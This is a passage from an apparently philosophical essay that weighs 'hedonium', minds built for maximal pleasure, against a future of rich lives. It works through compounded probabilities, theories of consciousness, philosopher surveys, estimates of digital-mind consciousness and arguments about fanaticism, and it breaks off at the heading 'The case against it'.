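The possibility of pain also reduces the expected value. If the conscious design has a 0.2 chance of intense pleasure and a 0.05 chance of equally intense pain, the net is 0.15, and k must exceed about 222. If the two chances are equal, the expected gain disappears, and no value of k can restore it, because k multiplies the pain as well as the pleasure. If pain can be more intense than pleasure, so that the same resources could produce three times as much of it, a chance of pain of about 0.07 would cancel a 0.2 chance of pleasure.

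A design that fails through random faults is plausibly much more likely to feel nothing in particular than to feel extreme pain, since producing the worst possible experience presumably takes as much precision as producing the best. This is less reassuring about systematic mistakes. For example, if designers confused the process that makes an experience pleasant with a similar one that makes it unpleasant, they would optimize for pain.

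The risk of pain also matters on more theories than the chance of pleasure does. Many people who think pleasure on its own is worthless still think agony on its own is terrible. Suppose painful hedonium is worth −k on the rival theory as well as on total hedonism. The chance of pleasure then counts only in proportion to the chooser's 10 percent credence in total hedonism, while the chance of pain counts in full. A 2 percent chance of pain is enough to cancel a 20 percent chance of pleasure, even before she considers the rich lives she would be giving up. She would therefore need designers to be far better at avoiding pain than at producing pleasure.

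### When the rich lives are digital too

So far, we have treated it as certain that the rich-lives future would contain conscious people. That is reasonable if they are biological. But a civilization that settles other galaxies might consist of people running on computers. If digital minds cannot be conscious, those people would have friendships and projects but no experiences, and hedonium would have no experiences either.

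Suppose the 0.3 chance that hedonium is conscious breaks down into a 0.6 chance that digital minds can be conscious at all and a 0.5 chance that hedonium is conscious if they can. Suppose also that digital people would certainly be conscious if any digital mind could be. The rich-lives future now scores 0.6 rather than 1, while hedonium still scores 0.006 × k, so k must exceed 100 rather than 167 for hedonium to score higher. The 0.6 cancels because it multiplies both scores, so only the doubts specific to hedonium affect the comparison.

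The more doubt hedonium and digital people share, the more of it cancels. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median respondent gave a 90 percent probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. If the shared factor is 0.9 instead of 0.6 and hedonium's overall chance of consciousness is still 0.3, k must exceed 150. Most of the doubt would then come from hedonium's extreme simplicity, which digital people would not share.

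The cancellation is incomplete if, on the rival theory, some things have value without consciousness. Someone might think that discovering a proof is an achievement even if nobody experiences the discovery, so unconscious digital people would still be worth something. Comparing hedonium with digital people may also change k, because k compares futures that use the same resources. If digital people need less energy than biological ones, the same galaxies can support more of them, which makes hedonium's advantage smaller. A chooser should therefore not take k from a comparison with biological people and then cancel a doubt that hedonium shares only with digital people.

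### How the product comes out too low

Multiplying probabilities can easily produce a misleadingly small number. The most common mistake is to use unconditional probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. Suppose the design works two times in three if the designers' theory of consciousness is true and never if it is false. If the theory has a probability of 0.3, the design has a 0.2 chance of working overall. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.3 to allow for the chance that the theory is false gives 0.06, which is wrong because the 0.2 already accounts for that chance.

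Yudkowsky calls a broader version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each, which multiplies to a little under 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures he should then have had at most a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. Silver may have been right to start with a low number, but a candidate who had passed four stages was probably stronger than Silver had assumed, so the probabilities for the later stages should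 have been higher.

Likewise, when we estimate condition 5 for hedonium, we have to assume that the first four hold, so the designers have been using a true theory of consciousness. Such a theory might help them identify which processes are pleasant, so their chance of success should be higher than if we didn't know whether the theory was true.

The moral and factual conditions may also be connected. Some people find hedonism plausible because they think pleasure is a simple feeling whose goodness is obvious to whoever has it. If that is the best argument for hedonism, then assuming hedonism makes it more likely that pleasure is simple, and a simple feeling is presumably easier to produce in a stripped-down mind. Illusionists, who think that consciousness as we ordinarily conceive of it doesn't exist, have little reason to be hedonists, so assuming hedonism should also lower one's credence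 in illusionism. For both reasons, q is probably somewhat higher than we would estimate if we ignored morality.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, even to a condition that would follow almost automatically from the others. If each condition gets 0.8, ten conditions have a joint probability of about 0.11, and twenty have about 0.01. *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, 2023) uses a chain like this for the opposite purpose, to argue that even a sceptic should give some AI systems at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious by 2030. It lists ten proposed requirements for consciousness, including a biological substrate or function, self-awareness, agency and a global workspace (a mechanism that broadcasts information throughout a system). For each, it stipulates a probability that consciousness requires it and a probability that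 no AI system will have it by 2030. Recurrent processing, a kind of feedback loop, has a 70 percent chance of being necessary and an 80 percent chance of being unmet, so it has a 56 percent chance of being a barrier. Multiplying the ten chances of not being a barrier gives about 0.1 percent.

Sebo and Long admit that their assumption of independence is very likely false. Meeting one requirement might make another harder to meet, but they think it is at least as likely to make another easier, since the human brain meets all ten. They give self-awareness, agency, a global workspace and the representation of one's own mental states each a 51 percent chance of not being a barrier. If either all four were barriers or none were, the overall probability would be about 0.8 percent, more than seven times the figure under independence.

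Some conditions, such as hedonism, can also look necessary when they are not, since additive list theorists can favour hedonium too. Suppose again that hedonium is worth a tenth of k on their theory if it works. If k is 1,000 and q is 0.06, a chooser with 50 percent credence in such a theory should add 0.5 × 0.06 × 100 = 3 to hedonium's score of 6.

Yudkowsky's advice never to use this style of reasoning seems too strong for hedonium. The chain rule is a theorem, so the product is correct if the conditional probabilities are. And few people have reliable intuitions about the probability of a conjunction that spans ethics, neuroscience and engineering. A better safeguard is to estimate q both as a whole and in parts. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one needs revising.

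### One design and several theories of consciousness

Condition 4 can hold even if the designers' theory of consciousness is false, because their design could still meet the requirements of whichever theory is true.

Suppose engineers build hedonium to satisfy a theory that has a probability of 0.3. A second theory, with a probability of 0.2, has vaguer requirements, and there is an even chance that the design satisfies them. On all the remaining theories it is unconscious. The two theories can't both be true, so we add their contributions:

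P(the design is conscious) = (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.4

If the design then has the same 0.2 chance of working on either theory, q is 0.08, the compounded credence is 0.008, and k must exceed 125.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, use the same rule of total probability to assess AI systems. They sort theories of consciousness into five levels, according to whether consciousness is taken to depend on behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the functions of a living organism, or an organism's dealings with its environment. For each level, they estimate the probability that a system has what consciousness would require at that level. They average the five estimates, weighting each by the credence that its level is the one that matters. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a similar average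 over 13 stances on consciousness. The five-level formula assumes that evidence about the system doesn't change one's credence in the theories. This assumption could fail for hedonium if engineers learned more about consciousness by building it.

A feature that matters on one theory can also be indirect evidence on another. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a system that integrates information and monitors its own processing. This is strong evidence of consciousness on a computational theory, but weaker evidence on a theory that requires the functions of a living organism. Organisms with those functions tend to process information this way, but so do many systems that lack them. This evidence may be especially misleading for hedonium, because its designers would keep the computations they thought necessary and remove everything else, including whatever usually accompanies those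 computations in animals.

A design that satisfies the most demanding theory of consciousness does not necessarily satisfy the rest. Chandaria and colleagues begin with a model in which the theories are nested, but give it up because of patients with complete locked-in syndrome, who are awake and conscious but cannot move or speak. These patients have the right computations and none of the behaviour. Hedonium would be similar, since a mind stripped down to its reward circuitry does not need behaviour. Its internal design would not persuade someone who thinks that consciousness depends on behaviour that it is conscious.

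Designers could make hedonium satisfy more theories, but the extra machinery would use resources. In the example above, making it certain to satisfy the second theory would raise the chance of consciousness from 0.4 to 0.5, so the addition would be worthwhile only if it reduced k by less than a fifth. The hedonium with the highest expected value may therefore be less efficient than the hedonium that would be best if one theory of consciousness were certain.

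### How the product comes out too high

The chain can also leave something out. Sebo and Long's table therefore includes an "X factor" for requirements and interactions they had not thought of. They gave it a 67.5 percent chance of being a barrier, which reduces their result from about 0.3 percent to about 0.1 percent.

One candidate for hedonium's X factor is whether copies count. The most efficient arrangement would probably repeat one tiny blissful process an enormous number of times. Condition 2 requires the value of separate experiences to add up, but a trillion identical processes may not produce a trillion experiences. They might produce one experience that happens in many places. Even if they do produce a trillion, a total hedonist might doubt that exact repetitions add value. Chandaria and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's related question about how many subjects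 a single AI system supports today. If there is an even chance that copies don't count, the compounded credence falls from 0.006 to 0.003, and k must exceed about 333. Designers could avoid the problem by adding variety, but that would also use resources.

Finally, people tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although adding details can never make it more probable. Judging a combination of claims more probable than one of the claims in it is called the conjunction fallacy. It is an easy mistake to make about hedonium, because the steps for making it are easy to picture and each seems to lead to the next. But the whole sequence cannot be more probable than its least probable step. Someone who gives hedonism a probability of 0.05 cannot consistently have a compounded credence above 0.05, however likely the engineering is to succeed.

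## What evidence there is for each probability and for the value ratio

The probabilities multiplied in the last section were made up. Surveys of philosophers about hedonism, and experiments by neuroscientists meant to decide between theories of consciousness, give us some evidence we could use to replace them. But almost nobody has studied how much pleasure a given amount of energy could produce.

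### What philosophers think about well-being

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the answers to a survey of academic philosophers. In late 2020, 7,685 people were invited to take part, and 1,785 completed it. Each participant was asked 40 main questions and a random sixth of 60 more specialized ones, and could choose to answer the rest. The specialized questions included one on well-being, which about 970 people answered, and one on consciousness, which about 1,020 answered. In the table, the middle column counts everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and the last column leaves out people who endorsed more than one.

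| Answer | Accept or lean towards | This answer only |
|---|---|---|
| *Well-being* | | |
| Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Hedonism/experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| *Consciousness* | | |
| Functionalism | 33.0% | 29.5% |
| Dualism | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Identity theory | 13.3% | about 11% |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Eliminativism | 4.5% | 3.8% |

The figure of 12.7 percent probably overstates support for hedonism. Its label includes experientialism, and someone could think that only experiences matter to well-being without thinking that only their pleasantness matters. Hedonium also requires value to add up across experiences without limit, and PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists no question on population ethics. The nearest question is on normative ethics, where 30.6 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Consequentialism includes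 every view that judges acts by their outcomes, whatever makes an outcome good.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so a computer that did the same things would have the same states. The chain rule uses the probability that hedonium is conscious given that hedonism is true, so it would help to know whether hedonists are unusually likely to be functionalists. The organizers' list of the strongest correlations between answers goes down to 0.35 in absolute value and includes no pair linking hedonism with a view of consciousness, so any such correlation is probably weaker than that.

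This still leaves a lot of room. If the two answers were independent, about 4.2 percent of philosophers would be both hedonists and functionalists, and a third of hedonists would be functionalists. With a correlation of 0.35, the joint share would be about 9.7 percent, and three quarters of hedonists would be functionalists. (This is a rough calculation that treats each answer as a yes or a no, whereas the organizers used a five-point scale.)

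None of these shares is the probability that a view is true. If ten philosophers each had 10 percent credence in hedonism and 90 percent in an objective list, all ten would choose the objective list in a survey, although their average credence in hedonism would be 10 percent. The survey could also overstate credence in hedonism, because many of the 12.7 percent may only lean towards it.

The shares also depend on who is asked and how. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 percent of those who took a side were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. About 89 percent of respondents would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one if asked this before a similar question about pushing a man off a bridge, but only about 78 percent if asked afterwards. Yaden and Anderson put 30 of the survey's questions to 314 philosophers and measured their personality,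 numeracy and life experiences to test whether these predict philosophical views. To the extent that they do, agreement among philosophers is weaker evidence than it looks.

The survey is still a reason not to dismiss hedonism. Roughly one in eight of the philosophers who answered accepted it or leaned toward it after hearing the standard objections, so someone with a credence of 0.1 percent would need to explain why she is so much more confident than they are that it is false. Credences of 5 percent and 20 percent both seem defensible.

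### What theories of consciousness imply for a hedonium design

An engineer needs more detail than "functionalism" provides. The main scientific theories have different implications for a computer built to feel pleasure.

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, information becomes conscious when a central system with limited capacity broadcasts it to specialized systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning. A computer could have this architecture. But Bostrom's hedonium saves resources by leaving out memory, perception and language, the systems that would receive the broadcast. Reward circuitry on its own has no workspace, so on this theory it probably feels nothing. It is unclear how much a designer would have to put back. If a workspace with three tiny modules is enough, hedonium could still need very few resources, but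 defenders of the theory may not accept that something so simple is conscious.

On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the mind represents itself as being in that state. Hedonium would then need some self-monitoring, which could run on a computer and might need few resources. On some versions, the representation is enough even when the state it represents doesn't exist. The most efficient design might then be a system that represents itself as being in bliss and does nothing else. A hedonist may reasonably wonder whether such a system has what she means by pleasure.

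Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, equates consciousness with a physical system's causal structure. Its measure of consciousness, phi, is roughly how much more the whole system constrains its own past and future states than its separate parts do. Software is irrelevant on this theory. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have argued that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain, because its components have so little causal influence on one another. Hedonium would have to be specially built hardware with dense physical feedback. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a simple grid of logic gates could then be more conscious than a person, and Tononi accepted the implication. If the theory is true, consciousness might therefore be easy to build, but that leaves open how to make it pleasant.

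Others, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, tie consciousness to living bodies. Seth thinks feelings are closely connected to how an organism regulates itself and stays alive. On a view like this, a simulated body would feel nothing, just as a simulated stomach digests no food. Hedonium would then have to be alive, or very similar to a living thing, and would use some of its energy to feed and repair itself.

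Workspace and higher-order theorists care about the program and need not care about the hardware, while Tononi thinks only the hardware matters. A design that satisfied all four groups would have broadcasting, self-monitoring, physical feedback and a metabolism. It would be a lot like an animal's brain and lose most of hedonium's efficiency.

### Experiments that set the theories against each other

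The best-known test is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on predictions that would count against them. The Cogitate Consortium published its results in *Nature* in 2025, comparing integrated information theory with the neural version of workspace theory. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

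If integrated information theory is right, areas at the back of the cortex should represent what a person sees for as long as it is visible, and should stay synchronized with one another. The researchers found the lasting representation but not the lasting synchronization. If workspace theory is right, the prefrontal cortex should represent what a person sees and show a burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears. The researchers could read some features from prefrontal activity, such as whether the picture was a face or an object, but not others, and the burst when the picture disappeared was mostly missing.

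Both theories therefore failed some of their own tests. The first results came out in 2023, and later that year more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because they thought press coverage had made the theory look better supported than it was. Its supporters rejected the label, and neither camp gave up its position.

This changes little for someone estimating the probability that hedonium is conscious. If the results were about equally surprising on both theories, the odds between them stay the same and some credence moves to untested theories. The experiment also could not answer the questions that matter most for hedonium. Every participant had a living human brain, with a workspace, physical feedback and a metabolism, so no result could show which of these a mind can do without. The experiment also studied people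 looking at pictures rather than feeling pleasure.

### Estimates for digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds*, by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, reports a median probability of 90 percent that computers could in principle be conscious. This may be too high, because many respondents worked on digital minds or AI, and people who doubt that computers could ever be conscious are less likely to choose that work. Philosophers were more doubtful in 2020. When they were asked which groups have some conscious members, 39.2 percent accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 26.8 percent rejected it. One result is a median probability and the other is a share of people, and someone could think that conscious computers are possible without expecting anyone to build them. Still, the gap suggests that 90 percent is near the top of the reasonable range.

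Sebo and Long's figure of about 0.1 percent is a poor guide to hedonium because it concerns AI systems that might exist by 2030. Engineers trying to build hedonium would have a better chance because they would have much longer and would be aiming at consciousness, but removing everything they thought unnecessary would lower the odds.

The Digital Consciousness Model, published in 2026 by Rethink Priorities, bears more directly on that second point. The model gives each system the same starting probability of being conscious, then updates it on evidence about the system's features, according to each of its 13 stances. The final probabilities depend heavily on the starting one, so Rethink Priorities puts more weight on the size and direction of the change. It found that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much more strongly against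 consciousness in simpler AI systems. Stripped-down hedonium would lack most of the features that the model treats as signs of consciousness. It might be conscious anyway, but an observer would have little evidence of that besides the theory its designers used.

Philosophers' views of simple animals show the same pattern.

| Are some members conscious? | Accept or lean towards yes | Reject |
|---|---|---|
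| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% |

If each hedonium mind were as simple as a worm's, someone who shares the doubts about worms should be much less than 90 percent confident that it would be conscious, even if she is sure that a digital human would be. But she should not simply multiply the figures for worms and future AI systems, because some people doubt both for the same reason.

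### What makes an experience feel good

A conscious design might still feel no pleasure, and there is no agreed account of what pleasure is. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* considers three ways to resolve a conflict of intuitions. The pleasures of a hot bath and a good joke seem to have something in common, and we can often say which is greater, but they feel so different that it is hard to find any single quality they share.

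Response theorists think that what pleasures have in common is our attitude to them. On one version, a sensation is pleasant if and only if the person who feels it wants to be feeling it. This is the most convenient theory for an engineer, because it makes pleasure a relation between a sensation and a desire to be having it. She could build a mind with a single dull sensation and an overwhelming desire for it to continue. But a hedonist may suspect that this mind feels nothing especially good and merely has a strong preference. Desire theorists about well-being would be more inclined to count the result as good.

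Split experience theorists think the pleasantness of an experience is a distinct part of it, roughly as the sweetness of a drink is distinct from its temperature. If they are right, it might be possible to produce that part on its own, and hedonium would then be relatively simple. But the theory does not identify the physical process that produces the pleasantness.

The article rejects both and defends dimensionalism, on which pleasure and pain are opposite directions along a dimension in which experiences vary. On this view, pleasure is like the volume of a sound. An engineer with the right control could turn it up to the hardware's limit. But volume always belongs to some sound, and pleasure presumably always belongs to some experience, so a mind with nothing in it except pleasure may be impossible. If so, designers would have to include some other content, and nobody knows how little would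 be enough. Dimensionalism also supports the single scale for all pleasures and pains that total hedonism needs. Without such a scale, k has no exact value even for a hedonist.

Bostrom's machine simulates the brain's reward circuitry, which has more than one function. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson removed nearly all the dopamine from certain areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but their facial reactions to a sweet taste, which resemble those of human babies, stayed normal. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting rather than liking. A designer who copied the dopamine system in the belief that it produced pleasure could fill galaxies with craving instead of pleasure. Later work in Berridge's laboratory found small "hotspots" in rats' brains, about a cubic millimetre in one region, where opioid drugs increased the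 liking reactions.

That is the closest anyone has come to finding a place in the brain where pleasure can be increased. But the drugs worked in an intact animal, and the researchers inferred its pleasure from its facial expressions. Whether a hotspot separated from the rest of the brain would feel anything is as unclear as whether hedonium would. So an engineer today could choose between several incompatible specifications for hedonium, but would have no accepted test of whether the result felt good.

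### How large k might be

Shulman wrote in 2012 that computronium devoted to other tasks would matter "orders of magnitude" less than hedonium to a hedonistic utilitarian. This is the nearest thing to a published estimate of k, but he gave no number or calculation. His main argument compared pleasure with pain. He expected the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule (H) and the pain that dolorium produces per joule (D) to be equal by default, because whatever reflection, memory and decision-making consciousness requires, it should require equally for both.

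This matters for k because human experience seems to suggest that pain can be much stronger than pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution explains the difference. An animal loses far more potential offspring by dying than it gains by mating once, so the pain of a deadly injury may exceed the pleasure of an orgasm. Designers of artificial minds would face no such pressure and could set pleasure as high as the hardware allowed.

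One reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves easily causes horrific pain, whereas pleasure is hard to produce. Shulman answered that these facts also come from the way evolution attached pain to damage. This is a good answer to the claim that pleasure must be weaker than pain, but it doesn't show that the two take equal resources to produce. Symmetry is a reasonable starting assumption for someone with no other information. Knutsson (2017) granted in his reply that beings could be made to feel more pleasure and pain than humans can, and focused on Shulman's remarks on energy efficiency, intensity and symmetry.

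Some people doubt that any experience can be much better than ordinary contentment. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which prioritizes preventing suffering, describes views on which people mainly want to get rid of unmet needs, so no pleasure is better than perfect contentment. Some Epicureans also held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If these views are right, a hedonium mind could be no better off at any moment than a perfectly contented person, and k could be large only because hedonium minds take fewer resources to run.

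It therefore helps to treat k as a product of two ratios, one for cost and one for intensity:

k = (hedonium minds per unit of resources ÷ people per unit of resources) × (pleasure per hedonium mind ÷ pleasure per person)

The first ratio is easier to estimate. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while humanity's total energy use is somewhat more than 2,000 watts per person. A civilization that could keep brains in bliss without houses, farms or vehicles could support roughly 100 times as many minds on the same energy. If each felt ten times as much pleasure as a person in the rich-lives future, k would be 1,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and the factor of 100 applies only to biological people who live as we do. If the rich-lives future consists of people running on computers, they already need no farms or vehicles, and the remaining saving would come from removing the parts of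 their minds that pleasure doesn't need. If pleasure needs a tenth of a mind's computation and hedonium is five times as intense, k is only 50.

The best available argument for the second ratio is indirect. Moorhouse and MacAskill support their claim about the best uses of resources by pointing out that wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are far larger than nearly all the others. The effectiveness of health programmes seems to follow the same pattern. These are weak analogies for pleasure. Cities grow partly because they are already large, and people cite papers that others have cited, but no obvious process like this makes some feelings enormously better than others.

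Moorhouse and MacAskill also quote people who have had extraordinary experiences. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. If he meant this literally and the bliss lasted five seconds, each second of it would be about 60 million times as valuable as a second of his ordinary life. They say the remark is probably hyperbole and doubt that he would have made the trade.

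The survey they cite at least asked people for numbers. Most respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second, and many of them gave much higher ratios. If intensities follow a Pareto distribution, a common model of fat tails, the chance that a person's top experience is at least r times as intense as the next is 1/r^α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. If half of people report a ratio of at least 2, α is 1. Doubling any intensity threshold then halves the share of experiences above it. In a sample of 10,000 experiences from such a distribution, the most intense would typically be several thousand times as intense as the median one.

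That would make a k in the thousands look modest, but the survey can't support it. People have no unit for intensity, so someone who says "twice as intense" may only mean "clearly more intense". They are also comparing memories, and may remember an event as exceptional because it was a wedding or a birth. Unless we already know the shape of the distribution, we can infer little about the ratio between a peak and an average day from the ratio between two peaks. All the answers come from human brains, while k depends on what a mind built for pleasure could feel and how much energy it would use. The survey is some evidence that pleasures differ greatly in intensity, but almost none about how large the differences can get.

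Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion does not require a large k. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than half of the value of the best feasible one, so by a total hedonist's standard a rich-lives future fails their test if k is just over 2. Someone with a compounded credence of 0.006 needs k to exceed 167 to favour hedonium. A reader could therefore accept their whole argument about narrow targets and still think k is too small to justify betting on hedonium.

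They also make a point in hedonium's favour: if we are unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed, our expected distribution is fat-tailed anyway, because the extreme possibilities dominate the average. For example, if k has a 50 percent chance of being 10, a 40 percent chance of being 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of being a million, its expected value is about 100,000, almost all of it from the last possibility. But the designs with the highest k probably cut the most from the mind, which makes them the least likely to feel anything. If the million-fold design had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, it would contribute 0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to the expected value, rather than 100,000. An average over k should therefore also weight each value by its design's chance of working.

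### Three sets of numbers

The table below gives illustrative low, middle and high values for the five conditions. The middle value for hedonism is close to the share of philosophers who favour it, although that share is not a probability. The middle value for consciousness allows for doubts about whether very simple minds are conscious. No study supports any particular number for the last condition, that a conscious design feels the intended pleasure.

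| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism is true | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Value adds up without limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| This kind of pleasure counts | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| **Moral credence (p)** | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| The design is conscious | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It feels the intended pleasure | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Design credence (q)** | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| **Compounded credence (p × q)** | 0.000001 | 0.0009 | 0.063 |
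| k required if w is 1 | 1,000,000 | about 1,100 | about 16 |
| k required if w is 10 | about 10 million | about 10,800 | about 133 |

Each value assumes that the conditions above it hold, as the chain rule requires. The table also assumes that the rich-lives future is certain to contain conscious people, that hedonium is worth nothing on the rival theory, and that failed designs feel nothing rather than pain. The value of the rich-lives future on the rival theory, in hedonist units, is w.

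Assuming all the low values at once is more extreme than assuming any one of them, and the same is true of the high values. If each of the five conditions had an independent 10 percent chance of deserving a value as low as the one in the low column, the chance that all five did would be 1 in 100,000. The chances are probably not independent, since someone who is too confident about one condition may be too confident about the others, but the true range is still narrower than it looks in the table.

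Someone who can't decide between the columns should average the compounded credences, not the required values of k. If she finds the three equally plausible, her compounded credence is about 0.021, nearly all of it from the high column, and with w at 1 hedonium needs a k of only about 47. Even if she gives the high column 1 chance in 10 and divides the rest equally between the other two, hedonium needs a k of about 150, far below the middle column's 1,100. Being pessimistic about most of the evidence is therefore not enough to favor the rich-lives future unless she is also confident that the high column is wrong. Compared with people who live as we do, hedonium would gain a factor of 100 from keeping only brains, so a k of 47 is not hard to imagine. Compared with digital people, it would lose most of that factor and have to make up the difference through intensity, the part of k for which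 the evidence is weakest.

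## Fanaticism and whether small credences should decide

On the estimates in the last section, the chance that every claim the case for hedonium depends on is true could be 6 percent or one in a million. A defender can accept even the lowest figure and reply that hedonium might be good enough to make up for it. This works only if a large enough value can make up for any probability, however small.

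Philosophers call that claim fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives a precise version: for any probability above zero and any sure gain, some finite prize is so valuable that a gamble with that probability of the prize, and otherwise nothing, is better than the sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a matching claim about losses, that a sure loss of any size is better than a tiny chance of some far larger loss.

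Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is a fanatic in this sense. The standard illustration is Bostrom's Pascal's mugging. A mugger promises to create an astronomical amount of value if his victim hands over her wallet. She is almost sure he is lying, but if she maximizes expected value and he promises enough, it seems she should pay. Baker points out that the same problem arises with moral theories. If enough is at stake on some theory, under MEC a person should act on it even if she is nearly certain that it is false.

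### Sensitivity to stakes

Fanaticism is a much stronger claim than the claim that stakes matter. Susan, who splits the drug between a human and a chimpanzee, lets the stakes influence her, but she could still refuse to pay the mugger, because accepting a gamble at one probability doesn't commit anyone to accepting gambles at every probability.

With a compounded credence of 0.6 percent, hedonium needs a k above 167. That probability is small, but ignoring probabilities of this size usually seems to be a mistake. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. Someone who dismisses hedonium only because 0.6 percent is small reasons in much the same way.

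If the compounded credence is one in a billion, k must be above a billion to favor hedonium, and the bet looks far more like Pascal's mugging than it does at 0.6 percent. There is no sharp line between the two cases. But rejecting fanaticism is not enough reason to turn down hedonium at 0.6 percent, and someone who accepts the bet at those odds can still refuse it at one in a billion.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

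Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, resembles the choice about hedonium. A donor has $2,000. She can give it to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making it possible to run infinitely many blissful lives. Most people would save the life, even though the research has the higher expected value on a total view. Wilkinson shares this intuition but gives it little weight, because people reason badly about small probabilities.

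His arguments for fanaticism don't assume that people should maximize expected value. The simplest, which comes from Nick Beckstead, starts with one life saved for certain. It seems better to save ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999, and better still to accept another tiny reduction in probability for vastly more lives. After enough trades, the probability of saving anyone is as small as we like. If each trade is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. If each trade lowers the probability by a hundredth of its current value, the probability falls from certainty to 0.6 percent after about 510 trades and to one in a billion after about 2,060.

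Beckstead and Thomas (2020) argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that we must choose between three unattractive kinds of theory. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Timid theories permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third kind denies that "better than" is transitive. Someone who wants to refuse hedonium at one in a billion, whatever k is, therefore has to be timid at some point between certainty and one in a billion, or give up transitivity.

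Wilkinson argues that timidity has worse problems than it may seem. Suppose that, at some small probability, no prize, however large, is better than saving a thousand lives for certain. If some prize at that probability is better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying both sides by a thousand reverses the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. If instead no prize at that probability is better than even the smallest sure gain, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. A tiny difference in probability would then matter more than any number of lives.

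His other arguments concern things that nobody can change. A person who adds up all the value in history doesn't know how much there was in ancient Egypt. If she is uncertain enough about this, her uncertainty can outweigh the effect of a sure gain. The gamble is then at least as likely as the sure gain to bring history's value up to any given total, and more likely for some totals. Stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly all decision theorists accept, therefore implies that she should take the gamble. But if she rejects fanaticism, she would refuse the same gamble once she knew how much value there was in ancient Egypt. It seems absurd that a choice about malaria could depend on how uncertain she is about ancient Egypt.

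Wilkinson makes this worse by imagining that the agent could spend years studying the ancient Indus Valley until she had no uncertainty left. She knows that, whatever she learned, she would judge the gamble no better than the sure gain. Yet until she does the research, she has to prefer the gamble.

This requires a great deal of uncertainty. For Cauchy distributions, which have very fat tails, Wilkinson shows that the result holds if the spread is at least the sure gain divided by the probability of the prize. At 0.6 percent, that is about 167 times the value of the rich-lives future, with its 20 billion galaxies of happy people. Nobody is that uncertain about the value of ancient Egypt, though someone might be about the rest of the universe. The argument would also have to treat uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about history, which assumes that the theories share a common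 scale.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another argument, adapted from Kacper Kowalczyk. Suppose we can either benefit one person, picked at random from a billion, or take a one-in-a-billion chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get more from the gamble, so the gamble is better for everyone. This is a strong case for taking gambles with tiny probabilities when the same people could benefit either way, but it doesn't apply to hedonium. The minds in the hedonium would exist only if the chooser took the gamble, and the people in the rich-lives future would exist only if she didn't, so the gamble isn't better for every member of a fixed group.

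### The case against it

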